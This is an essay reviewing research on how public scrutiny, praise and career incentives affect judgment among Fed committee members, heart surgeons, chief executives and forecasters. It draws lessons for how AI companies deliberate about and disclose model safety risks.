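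The researchers counted each member's statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that often appear together ("topics") and estimates each topic's share of a speech. They analysed two parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members presented views of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks, and Greenspan said little. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

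The table shows how a newcomer's behaviour changed relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average for all members before the change.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | Not measured | +3.5% |

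After publication, newcomers spent more time on data when discussing the economy and raised topics that their colleagues did not. When discussing policy, they kept to fewer topics, and some evidence suggests these were closer to everyone else's. Publication thus seems to have made newcomers better prepared but less willing to argue.

Some of these results are more secure than others. The effect on dissent was no longer statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used 70 topics instead of 40. They also found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used the dissents that Meade had coded by reading the transcripts. They then ran a placebo test that treated October 1990 as the date of the change. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy rose by a similar amount after this date, though not significantly. The increase in numbers during the policy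 discussion passed the test, since the placebo estimate there had the opposite sign.

The fall in questions may be the most worrying effect for an AI company considering publishing its safety deliberations. Members of the FOMC receive the same staff forecasts, so if one keeps quiet, the others still know most of the facts. At an AI company, a junior researcher may be one of very few people who have looked closely at a disturbing test result. If that researcher prepares excellent slides but doesn't question the chief executive's interpretation, the company could misjudge the danger.

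### Whether the committee's judgment improved

Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence on one another to compare the benefit of discipline with the harm from conformity. They reasoned that if a member's remarks contain useful information, colleagues will take up the same topics later. Their measure gives more weight to influencing an influential colleague, somewhat like the ranking of web pages. After publication, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, by about 2% to 7% within a meeting and 1% to 6% from one meeting to the next. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity, and that the net effect on the information available to the committee was positive. They add that this does not prove that monetary policy improved.

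However, the measure could mistake conformity for influence. If Greenspan keeps returning to the same topics and newcomers respond to publication by echoing them, their remarks at one meeting will resemble his at the next, and they will look influential. The within-meeting result is less open to this objection because it starts from the discussion of the economy, where newcomers became less like their colleagues. But the within-meeting evidence of influence on Greenspan is also weaker.

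Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy more directly. They built a mathematical model of how members form and voice recommendations, and fitted it to 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings. According to the model, publication made correct recommendations more likely in recessions and less likely in booms. It helped overall, if errors in the two situations are considered equally bad. The main reason is that members who habitually lean towards high or low rates hide this when outsiders are reading, because they want to seem competent and impartial. If so, this audience bias brings members' stated views closer to the truth. But the researchers had no independent list of correct recommendations, so they inferred which ones were correct from the model, which assumes among other things that some members always know the true state of the economy.

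They also found that once presidents knew their words would become public, they favoured lower interest rates when unemployment in their own district was high relative to the national rate. Before that, there was no statistically clear relationship. Regional boards appoint the presidents, who may therefore want to impress their boards as well as economists in Washington.

### Delay, private debate and public reasons

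Fed committee members changed their behaviour even though nobody outside would read their words for five years, so delaying publication does not by itself restore candour. The delay may have softened the effect, but the Fed never tried immediate publication, so we cannot compare the two. Delay does have another advantage for AI companies, because a description of a model's dangerous abilities is usually less useful to attackers after several years. But it would also postpone accountability, and a company may have replaced a model several times before anyone outside can read why it was released.

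Another approach is to keep the debate private and publish the reasons, as Hansen and colleagues describe at the Bank of England. Its monetary policy committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting, and on the second its members read out prepared statements explaining their positions. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not those of the first. Members can ask naive questions on the first day without embarrassment, and they still have a reason to prepare well for the second. Hays, in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, reports that Meade expects Kevin Warsh, who reviewed the Bank's transcripts policy in 2014, to seek more open debate at the Fed too.

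The arrangement is sensible, but Hansen and colleagues inferred its benefits from American data and did not test it in Britain. A prepared statement may also become defensive bolstering if its author settled on a position before writing it. At an AI company, a forceful chief executive could dominate the private discussion and leave the others to write respectable reasons for a decision they had opposed. This would be harder if each person had to sign their own statement instead of the group issuing a single one.

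Dissent depends on norms as well as publication rules. Alan Blinder, another former governor, calls the FOMC "collegial", meaning that members are expected to fall in line behind the group. Meade found that members at the Bank of England dissented in an average of 17% of official votes in the years after mid-1998, far more often than FOMC members. Outsiders who see regular dissent are less likely to read any one instance as a sign of incompetence or crisis. AI companies have no custom of public dissent, so the first safety official to publish one would probably attract a lot of attention.

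### Published death rates for heart surgery

Coronary bypass surgery creates a new route for blood around a blocked artery. New York began publishing death rates from the surgery for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) investigated whether these "report cards" were good for patients.

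Earlier studies by Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) had found large improvements in New York. Peterson's group estimated that the report cards had lowered the death rate within 30 days of surgery by 0.7 percentage points. Other researchers found plausible reasons for the improvements. Some hospitals with poor ratings changed how they provided care, and highly rated hospitals and surgeons attracted more patients.

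But surgeons can also improve their figures by refusing to operate on people who are likely to die. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Fifty-nine percent of cardiologists, who refer people to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys suggested that report cards had little effect on decisions.

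An example with invented numbers shows how the published death rate can fall while more people die. Suppose a hospital operates on 80 healthier patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 sick ones with a 10% risk. It can expect 2.8 deaths, a rate of 2.8%. It then turns away ten of the sick patients, whose risk of death without surgery is 20%. Among the 90 patients it still operates on, it can expect 1.8 deaths, so its published rate falls to 2.0%. But the ten it refused add two expected deaths, bringing the total to 3.8.

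To detect this, a researcher has to follow everyone who might have had the operation, including those who did not. Dranove and colleagues studied about 1.8 million elderly Americans who went into hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Because a heart attack is an emergency, hospitals have little control over who arrives with one, whereas surgeons can usually decide whether to perform a bypass. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, and judged how sick patients were by how much hospital care each had needed in the previous year.

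In the two states, the group of patients who received bypasses became healthier relative to all heart attack patients, by roughly 3.5 to 7 percentage points. Heart attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 points more likely to have a bypass within a year, from a base of about 13%, but all the extra operations went to those who had not been in hospital the year before. Among the sicker patients, use of angioplasty, in which doctors widen an artery with a balloon instead of operating, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points from about 9%. Patients also waited longer for treatment.

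Healthier patients gained a little, with slightly fewer returning to hospital with heart failure. Sicker patients did considerably worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about half a point on a base of 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when New York's report cards took effect, but did not change significantly under another. Spending on hospital care rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the first few years.

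They also explain the earlier findings. When they looked only at bypass patients, as the earlier researchers had, they too found that deaths fell, by about one percentage point over a year. But outcomes for sick heart attack patients worsened in the same data, which suggests that much of the fall came from a change in who had surgery.

### Risk adjustment and blame

New York and Pennsylvania had anticipated part of this problem. They adjusted death rates for patients' recorded condition, using more clinical detail than other states did, to give surgeons credit for taking on sicker patients. The dispute is about whether such an adjustment can be good enough.

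Dranove and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. One is that surgeons know more about their patients than the form records. Two diabetic patients may have the same predicted risk even though the surgeon can see that one has a much more severe case. Refusing that patient improves the surgeon's score. Another is that weak surgeons have an extra motive to avoid the sick, because skill probably matters most in difficult cases. If they operate only on healthier patients, their results will look much like those of the best surgeons.

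Even if the adjustment is right on average, a surgeon who dislikes risk has a final reason to turn away sick patients. A surgeon who performs 100 operations a year with a true death rate of 2% will, by chance, lose five or more patients about one year in twenty. Results vary more among sicker patients, and a bad year on the public record can ruin a reputation, while a lucky year brings a smaller benefit.

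This is blame avoidance, as in the drug-approval experiment, but here it harmed real patients. The report card includes a patient's death on the operating table, but not a death from heart disease after the surgeon declines to operate.

The case against the report cards is strong but has gaps. Only New York and Pennsylvania had them, so some other change in those states could have affected the results. Dranove and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the two with nearby states only, and by allowing for a separate trend in the two states. The harm to sick patients remained in both checks, although the rise in spending became less certain. Refused procedures also cannot fully explain the size of the harm, because readmissions for heart failure rose by more than the use of angioplasty fell, and bypass rates among the sick barely changed in the main analysis. The researchers suspect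 that delays and a general caution about treating sick patients contributed.

Only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had suffered a heart attack, so the evidence on outcomes is of little use for judging the rest. The data end in 1994, and hospitals may have improved over a longer period as weak surgeons stopped performing bypasses and others invested in their skills.

Report cards may also have helped some very sick patients by matching them with capable hospitals, even as other hospitals turned such patients away. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a rough proxy for high quality, began to receive sicker heart attack patients. Bypass patients became healthier at other hospitals but not at teaching hospitals.

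One remedy is to report on everyone with an illness, whether or not they have an operation, so that a hospital cannot improve its figures by refusing surgery to people who need it. Pennsylvania later introduced a report card of this kind for heart attacks. California and Wisconsin also reported deaths by illness, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that doctors there changed whom they treated. The rate of heart failure among heart attack patients in those two states fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. These results are encouraging, but the two states used cruder data, which may have made doctors take the report cards less seriously.

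Keeping the scores confidential is another option. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post on this research, concludes that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when the public can see them. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence from New York and Pennsylvania, because Dranove and colleagues did not compare public report cards with confidential ones. If it is correct, confidentiality would remove surgeons' reason to refuse patients, but also much of their reason to improve.

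### How AI safety decisions differ

An AI company that the public judged by its accidents after release could similarly protect its score by keeping its most dangerous models for internal use, where outsiders would be less likely to learn of an accident. The equivalent of reporting on everyone with an illness would be reporting on every model above some level of capability, including models the company never releases. Otherwise, a published risk report could look reassuring because of what the company chose to leave out.

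Even with complete coverage, AI leaders make too few comparable decisions for their results to show much about their judgment. Suppose one surgeon has a true death rate of 2% and another 4%. Over 300 operations each, they can expect 6 and 12 deaths, and an observer will usually guess correctly from the totals which surgeon is which. Now suppose one AI company runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe with each major release and another runs a 1% risk. The safer company has a 99% chance of getting through ten releases without a catastrophe, and the riskier one has a 90% chance. An observer who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely for a company would still give the higher one a 48% chance after ten releases without a catastrophe.

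Waiting for more data is not acceptable when a single bad outcome could harm a very large number of people. Surgeons can learn from colleagues' mistakes that do terrible harm to individual patients, but there might be no comparable chance to learn from an AI catastrophe. Lesser incidents and near misses are more frequent, so they could be a better basis for scoring. However, companies usually learn of these first and have some control over whether anyone else does. A company that searched hard for near misses and reported them all could look more dangerous than one that hardly searched.

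There is also no agreed way to adjust for difficulty. New York could estimate the risk of a bypass from thousands of earlier operations on patients of known age and health. Nobody has a comparable record for a model with new abilities, so nobody can say how many incidents a careful company should expect from it. Companies would have good reason to argue that their own models were unusually hard cases, and evaluators could not use past results to settle the matter. Evaluators could still examine which tests a company ran and whether it followed up worrying results, which is closer to reading the Fed's transcripts than to counting deaths among a surgeon's patients. This would give companies a reason to prepare better evidence, but it might also make their staff less willing to voice doubts on the record.

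## Chief executives and finance chiefs: praise, flattery and overconfidence

Fed officials and heart surgeons changed their behaviour mainly because they feared looking bad. Company executives share that fear, but they also receive a lot of praise from journalists, directors and one another. Praise may make people too sure of their own ability, which could bias their risk judgments even if nobody asks for a particular answer. Chief executives rarely agree to take psychological tests, so researchers have mostly had to look for signs of overconfidence in company records.

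### Press praise and the price of acquisitions

A company that buys another usually pays more than the target's market value. The extra, called the acquisition premium, roughly measures how much more the buyer's chief executive thinks the target will be worth under new management. If a company worth $1 billion sells for $1.3 billion, the premium is 30%, and the buyer has to create $300 million of new value to break even.

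Hayward and Hambrick (1997) examined 106 large acquisitions and found that chief executives paid higher premiums after the press had praised them. Each highly favourable article was associated with a 4.8% increase in the premium. Premiums were also higher when the buyer had recently done well, and when its chief executive earned far more than the next-highest-paid executive, a pay gap the researchers treated as a sign of self-importance. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and lost more when premiums were higher.

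Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, tested whether narcissistic chief executives, who need more admiration than most people, respond more strongly to praise. They inferred narcissism from the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, how often press releases named the chief executive compared with other top managers, and how much more the chief executive earned than the next-highest-paid executive. In earlier work, the scores had agreed closely with the opinions of financial analysts who followed 40 of the executives (a correlation of 0.82).

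Researchers scored each press article about a chief executive from −2 (very critical) to +2 (wholly favourable). In a sample of 131 acquisitions between 2001 and 2008, less narcissistic chief executives paid an average premium of about 28% if they had received no recent praise and 35% if they had received one very favourable article. For highly narcissistic chief executives, the premium rose from 29% to 43%. On a $1 billion target, one very favourable article was therefore associated with an extra $70 million from less narcissistic chief executives and $140 million from highly narcissistic ones.

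In a separate sample of 152 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies, Chatterjee and Hambrick measured risk-taking by total spending on research, equipment and acquisitions. Less narcissistic chief executives spent more after a good year for the company and less after a bad one. Highly narcissistic ones responded less to the company's results and more to what the press had written about them.

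A high premium isn't necessarily a mistake, since a confident buyer may be right. Chatterjee and Hambrick avoid the word "overconfidence" for this reason, and they did not measure confidence directly. Praise might also change a decision without changing the chief executive's beliefs, because a board may hesitate to challenge someone the newspapers admire. Hayward and Hambrick found that their signs of hubris were more strongly linked to premiums when the chief executive also chaired the board and when company insiders held many of its seats, which suggests that independent directors can restrain a chief executive emboldened by praise.

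The articles appeared before the acquisitions, so the premiums cannot have caused the praise. But journalists like bold executives, and an executive who is already expanding aggressively may both get good press and make expensive deals. Chatterjee and Hambrick partly addressed this in the spending study by controlling for the previous year's spending, but they had no similar control for earlier premiums in the acquisitions study.

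### What happens after an award

Awards are a more visible form of praise, but their effects are harder to study because winners have usually just had several excellent years. Exceptional results depend partly on luck, so the next results tend to be closer to average. This regression to the mean can make an award look harmful. Sports fans speak of a jinx on athletes who appear on the cover of *Sports Illustrated*, though many of them would have done worse afterwards anyway.

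Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Superstar CEOs*, tried to separate the effect of an award from this statistical pattern. They collected national awards that *Business Week*, *Forbes*, *Time* and other organisations gave to chief executives between 1975 and 2002. They estimated the chance that each chief executive in their data would win each award, based on the company's size, valuation, industry and share returns over the previous three years, and the executive's age, sex and time in the job. For each of 264 awards, they paired the winner with a "predicted winner", the non-winner whose estimated chance was closest.

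The method suits awards because the judges are outsiders who must rely mostly on public information too. Malmendier and Tate checked the match on 15 characteristics they had not used to make it, such as profitability and pay. Winners differed from non-winners as a whole on 11 of these, but did not differ significantly from predicted winners on any.

The table shows how far companies' share returns fell below the level predicted from market movements and their performance in the three years before the award.

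| Time since award | Winners | Predicted winners | Difference (percentage points) | Difference with a stricter match (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | −18.3% | −10.1% | −8.2 | +2.4 (not significant) |
| Two years | −40.4% | −23.5% | −16.9 | −7.7 |
| Three years | −60.7% | −34.9% | −25.7 | −14.7 |

Predicted winners also fell far short, because neither group could sustain its pre-award returns. More than half of the winners' three-year shortfall would probably have happened without an award. The remaining 15 to 26 points are the estimated effect of winning. The estimate is at the lower end, with no harm in the first year, under the stricter method of matching people on each characteristic instead of on their overall chance of winning.

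The reason winners did worse is less clear. Their total pay rose by an average of $7.8 million in the year of the award, while predicted winners' pay fell slightly. Winners were also more likely to write books and to sit on five or more outside boards, although those results are statistically fragile. They may simply have become more powerful or more distracted. Malmendier and Tate did not measure overconfidence, so their study is better evidence that celebrity harms companies than that it biases judgment. Chatterjee and Hambrick found no effect of awards on risk-taking, but their spending study included only 48 cases where a chief executive had recently won an award.

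Award winners also became more likely to report quarterly profits that exactly matched analysts' forecasts. Malmendier and Tate interpret this as executives adjusting the figures to protect their image. If so, celebrity affected what these executives told the public, whether or not it changed their beliefs.

The harm occurred mostly in companies with weak shareholder rights. Winners at companies with strong shareholder rights did about as well as predicted winners. Malmendier and Tate conclude that boards should monitor chief executives more closely after an award, though many directors are probably inclined to monitor them less.

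### Flattery from peers

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, measured overconfidence more directly. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 large American companies, and the final sample included 451 of those who replied. They also surveyed directors and senior managers who dealt with these executives, and 3,135 replied.

The researchers asked these colleagues how often they had exaggerated their admiration or agreement. On average, each had overpraised the chief executive's insight on a strategic question 3.6 times in the past year and agreed with the chief executive's view 3.3 times without fully sharing it. In an interview, one manager recalled congratulating a chief executive on leading a company through a difficult period, without mentioning that conditions in the whole industry had been improving.

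Chief executives and their colleagues also rated the chief executive's strategic judgment and leadership on the same scale, from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". Park and colleagues treated the difference between the two ratings as overconfidence. Chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident, but the correlation was a modest 0.24, which means flattery accounts for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence.

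The overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly, and the poor results tended to continue. At companies already performing poorly, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery (a typical amount of variation between executives) eventually made the board 64% more likely to dismiss the chief executive.

Most of the flattery came from outside directors and from managers at other companies, not from subordinates afraid to give their boss bad news. Flattered chief executives heard about as much negative information as others did, but they seem to have given it too little weight. An AI leader could likewise read every worrying test result and still misjudge the danger, so a company cannot prevent this problem just by making sure that reports reach its leaders.

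Press praise also seemed to make chief executives stick to failing strategies, but the effect disappeared when Park and colleagues took flattery into account. They suggest that executives respect other executives' opinions more than journalists', and that good press has its effect mostly by attracting flattery. This is hard to reconcile with Chatterjee and Hambrick's results on acquisitions, although they did not measure flattery and so could not separate its effect from that of press praise.

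Causation might run the other way, since vain people may invite compliments. The results held when Park and colleagues controlled for narcissism and a desire for deference, and when they also controlled for the previous year's overconfidence in 313 of the chief executives. That makes reverse causation less likely, but the study was observational, and colleagues might flatter executives who are visibly becoming more sure of themselves.

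Leaders have some reason to resist flattery. In experiments with 4,612 participants, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, found that people often think a leader who grants favours to flatterers is naive. But the risk of looking naive can only discourage a leader who recognises the flattery and expects others to notice the favour. Park and colleagues report that people quickly spot flattery aimed at someone else but are much slower to spot it when they are the target.

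### Finance chiefs' forecasts

Forecasts are more direct evidence about judgment than share prices and strategies, because researchers can compare them with what happened. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey reported on more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market that senior finance executives made over ten years. Each executive gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the market's return, but the actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time.

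Duke University conducts the survey, and a longer run of it gave a slightly worse result, with the ranges containing the actual return 31.5% of the time between 2001 and 2017, according to the trade publication Benefits Canada. The finance chiefs' average forecast and the average return were both about 5% a year, so they were not too optimistic. But they underestimated how much returns vary, since their forecasts implied a standard deviation of only 5.5% and the actual figure was 17.1%.

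These figures account for nearly all of the error. If returns follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the forecast. A typical finance chief would therefore have given a range of about −2% to 12%, instead of about −17% to 27%. The narrower range would contain the actual return about 32% of the time, almost exactly the proportion in the survey.

This kind of error matters most for rare disasters. On the same assumptions, the finance chiefs' beliefs implied that the chance of the market losing at least 20% in a year was below one in 300,000, while the historical spread implies about one in 14. An AI leader could similarly have a sensible view of how a new model will probably behave and still greatly underestimate the chance of catastrophe.

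McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*, a note for a finance textbook, points out that finance chiefs' ranges were much too narrow even in calmer years, so the 2008 financial crisis does not excuse them. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were uncertain, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst at those times. The executives were similarly overconfident about their own companies' prospects.

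The study gives no good reason to blame this overconfidence on visibility. Survey researchers usually promise to keep individual answers confidential, and if Duke did so, the finance chiefs had no public audience to impress. Ben-David and colleagues could link some answers to particular companies, but that did not make the answers public. The study also had no unwatched group for comparison. People without an audience or a senior job make the same mistake. In a follow-up paper with other colleagues, Graham, Harvey and Payne mention laboratory participants who gave ranges that were too narrow for questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight.

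### Confident people in top jobs

Overconfident people may also be more likely to reach the top. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 managers are overconfident, and half of them take a big gamble, compared with a tenth of the others. If half the gambles in each group succeed and the company promotes everyone whose gamble succeeds, it will promote 50 overconfident managers and 40 others. Overconfident people would make up 20% of the managers but 56% of those promoted, even if praise had no effect on anyone.

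Selection of this kind could explain why executives are more overconfident than other people, if they are. It is a weaker explanation for differences among executives, all of whom have already been selected. Malmendier and Tate compared award winners with other successful chief executives, and Park and colleagues took earlier overconfidence into account. Chatterjee and Hambrick found that narcissism alone did not lead to higher spending or premiums but mattered in combination with praise, a result that is hard to explain if companies simply promote people who like risk.

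But none of these studies rules out selection. Malmendier and Tate could match executives only on characteristics they could observe, which did not include a taste for publicity. If executives who court journalists are more likely both to win awards and to neglect their companies, a difference that existed before the award would look like its effect.

### A prediction about celebrated AI leaders

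None of these researchers studied the head of a frontier AI company, so this is a prediction. Praise and flattery should make AI leaders more confident in their existing plans and slower to change them when results are disappointing. The effect on safety would depend on the plan. A leader admired for moving fast may dismiss a bad test result as a temporary problem, while one known for caution may trust the company's own safeguards too much and release a model that a less admired person would have held back.

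If Park and colleagues are right, compliments from other founders, directors, investors and officials will do more to make a chief executive overconfident than magazine covers will. The effect should be weaker in companies whose boards can overrule the chief executive. A board could guard against it by asking for stronger evidence before the next release whenever its chief executive has had unusually good publicity over the past year.

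It is harder to predict whether celebrated AI leaders will take more risk overall. They have more to lose, and Chatterjee and Hambrick note that award winners might become cautious for fear of losing their status. Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums*, call celebrity "a double-edged sword". AI leaders also face far more criticism than the executives in these studies, fewer than 2% of whom had press coverage that was negative on balance in any given year. Chatterjee and Hambrick had too few such cases to analyse, but they suggest that narcissistic chief executives might respond to criticism by taking bold risks to prove critics wrong. If so, public anger at a narcissistic AI leader could make a reckless release more likely.

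## Forecasters judged by reputation and forecasters judged by score

Political commentators, economists and stock analysts make many more predictions that outsiders can check than chief executives do, so researchers can compare what audiences reward with what proves accurate. Most of these forecasters are judged by their reputation among journalists, clients and employers. A few enter tournaments, where the organisers score them only on accuracy.

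### Fame and accuracy

Over about 20 years, Tetlock asked experts to predict the fates of dozens of countries. *Why pundits get things wrong* reports a total of 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, and the experts rated how likely each one was. According to a summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, the book that came out of the project, the experts barely beat giving every answer a one-third chance.

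How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than their experience or field. Tetlock calls people who explain everything through one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who draw on many small ones "foxes". Foxes were more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more. When events surprised them, foxes revised their estimates about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs about 19%. If the rule required a drop from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to about 72%.

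Journalists seem to prefer hedgehogs. *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) reports that experts who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and received less media attention (0.28). This way of thinking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in media attention. Tetlock thinks causation runs both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek attention. *Why pundits get things wrong* goes further and calls fame the best predictor of inaccuracy. This is probably an overstatement, because the clearest dividing line in Tetlock's book is between foxes and hedgehogs, and fame may mostly be a sign of being a hedgehog.

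The most extreme experts exaggerated either good or bad prospects. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* describes "boomsters", who gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance when only 15% came true, and "doomsters", who gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance when only 12% did. They gave these probabilities to a researcher, not a television audience, so they were probably not just performing. AI leaders can attract coverage by promising an end to disease or by warning of extinction, and some do both. If the media treat them like pundits, extreme estimates of risk will get more attention than moderate ones, but high estimates will not consistently get more than low ones.

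*How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* (Jung, Lu and Wu, 2019) tested whether recognition itself changes the forecasts of brokerage analysts, who predict companies' earnings. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks fund managers to vote for the best analysts in each industry, and the top three become "all-stars". The study compared the analysts who came third and fourth in 849 rankings between 2001 and 2014. Scores typically ran from 0 to 40, and these two analysts differed by an average of 1.57 points. In the year before the vote, their forecasts did not differ significantly in optimism, accuracy, boldness or frequency.

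After the vote, the new all-stars' forecasts were more optimistic, further from the consensus and more frequent than those of the runners-up. They were also less accurate, yet they moved share prices more. Because a small difference in votes decided who came third, this is better evidence than the studies of award-winning chief executives that fame makes forecasts worse. But the comparison shows only the difference between all-stars and runners-up, and some of that difference could come from runners-up who tried harder after a near miss.

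The all-stars may not have become more confident either. Optimistic forecasts bring in more trading commissions, because any investor can buy a share but few can sell one they don't own. An analyst who publishes too many optimistic forecasts loses credibility with investors, and Jung and colleagues suggest that all-stars have enough credibility to risk losing some. If so, fame changed what these analysts were willing to say, perhaps without changing what they believed.

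### Why a forecaster might follow the crowd

Most forecasters are not stars, and many have reason to stay close to what others have said. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments. Staying close to others' forecasts or choices to protect one's reputation is called reputational herding. It can be rational for the manager even when it deprives everyone else of information they need.

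As an example with invented numbers, suppose half of all economists are skilled, but nobody, including the economists, knows which half. A skilled economist's evidence points the right way 80% of the time and an unskilled one's 50% of the time, so the average accuracy is 65%. Everyone starts out thinking the economy has a 60% chance of growing next year and a 40% chance of shrinking. Economist A studies the data and predicts growth, which raises everyone's estimate of the chance of growth to about 74%. Economist B's evidence then points to a recession. B's evidence is as good as A's, so the two cancel out and B's estimate returns to 60%.

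B now has to make a public prediction. If clients expect it to be honest, they will later give an economist who was right a 62% chance of being skilled, and one who was wrong a 29% chance. Predicting a recession would leave B with an expected reputation of about 42%, and predicting growth with about 48%, so B predicts growth regardless of the evidence. Clients who understand this learn nothing from B and keep their estimate of the chance of growth at 74%, while clients who take B at face value raise theirs to about 84%. Anyone who had seen both economists' evidence would put it at 60%.

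This can reverse a decision. An investment that gains $1 million if the economy grows and loses $2 million if it shrinks is worth making only if the chance of growth is above two thirds. Both groups of clients would invest, but someone who had seen all the evidence would not. Every later economist would be in the same position as B, so a unanimous forecast could rest on one person's evidence. Likewise, if several AI companies judge the same kind of model safe, one after another, the later judgments may add little to the first.

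B does think growth is more likely, so B hasn't lied, but B has hidden how weak the case for it is. A board that asks an executive whether a model is safe invites the same kind of answer, and would learn more by asking for a probability and the evidence behind it.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding also required skilled managers to make similar mistakes. If skilled people tend to see the same evidence, two people who disagree look less skilled, and someone who is wrong along with everyone else has an excuse. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding doesn't require similar mistakes. The economists in the example make independent mistakes, and B still herds. B would be indifferent only if everyone had started out thinking growth and recession equally likely.

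### Careers that punish or reward boldness

Career concerns can push forecasters toward accuracy or toward the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and over bold forecasts even when these were no less accurate. Young analysts seem to have understood this. In a 1998 draft of the paper, Hong and colleagues reported that older analysts strayed further from the consensus and published their forecasts earlier.

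Employers also reward forecasts that suit them. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but that among equally accurate analysts, the optimistic ones were more likely to move. When an analyst covered a company whose shares the employer was helping to sell, accuracy mattered less to the analyst's career and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market mania of the late 1990s.

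Economists who forecast for the press have other incentives. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) studied the year-end forecasts that 118 economists gave to *Business Week* between 1971 and 1992, and found that they made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. Their forecasts of economic growth moved a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus with every ten years of experience, when growth was often only 2% or 3% (*The Numbers Game*, The University of Chicago Magazine, 1996).

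Age was probably not the cause, because forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. The increase was concentrated among 11 people who had founded consulting firms named after themselves. Lamont argues that owners want publicity more than employees do, and that a lucky radical forecast helps them more than a bad one hurts. The group is small, but the explanation fits the evidence on all-star analysts.

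Competition can have the same effect even if the prize is for accuracy. Suppose 20 economists compete for a prize for the closest forecast of growth, and the other 19 all predict 2%. An economist who also predicts 2% can expect a twentieth of the prize. One who predicts 4% wins all of it if growth turns out above 3%. If there is a 10% chance of that, predicting 4% is worth twice as much as predicting 2%. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) combines this kind of contest with concern for reputation in one model. Concern for reputation makes forecasters agree too much, competition makes them disagree too much, and they forecast honestly only if the two effects happen to cancel out.

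Heads of AI companies are more like Lamont's founders than like junior analysts, because they are already well known and their companies gain from publicity. But a safety researcher two years into the job who thinks a model is ten times as dangerous as colleagues do has much to lose by saying so and being wrong. The same company could therefore have a chief executive who exaggerates in public and a safety team whose members all give similar risk estimates.

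### Forecasting without a name

If reputation distorts forecasts, hiding the forecaster's name might help. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a survey of professional forecasters that publishes each person's forecast under a code number. The economist Dean Croushore, quoted by Marinovic and colleagues, explained in 1993 that anonymity lets forecasters take an extreme position they believe in without feeling pressure to conform. But he added that anonymous forecasters get no credit for good forecasts and no blame for bad ones, so they may take less care.

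Comparisons between the anonymous Philadelphia survey and surveys that print names are hard to interpret. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, looked for Lamont's pattern in the Philadelphia data and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark traced the conflict to a methodological difference between the surveys. Anonymity is an obvious possible explanation, since the public could follow the record of Lamont's forecasters by name, as *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* points out, but the surveys may also differ in other ways.

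Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey were more spread out than those in a survey that named its forecasters. That could mean that anonymous forecasters felt free to disagree, or that they exaggerated more. It's also unclear how much the two kinds of forecast differ, because industry experts told the researchers that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication.

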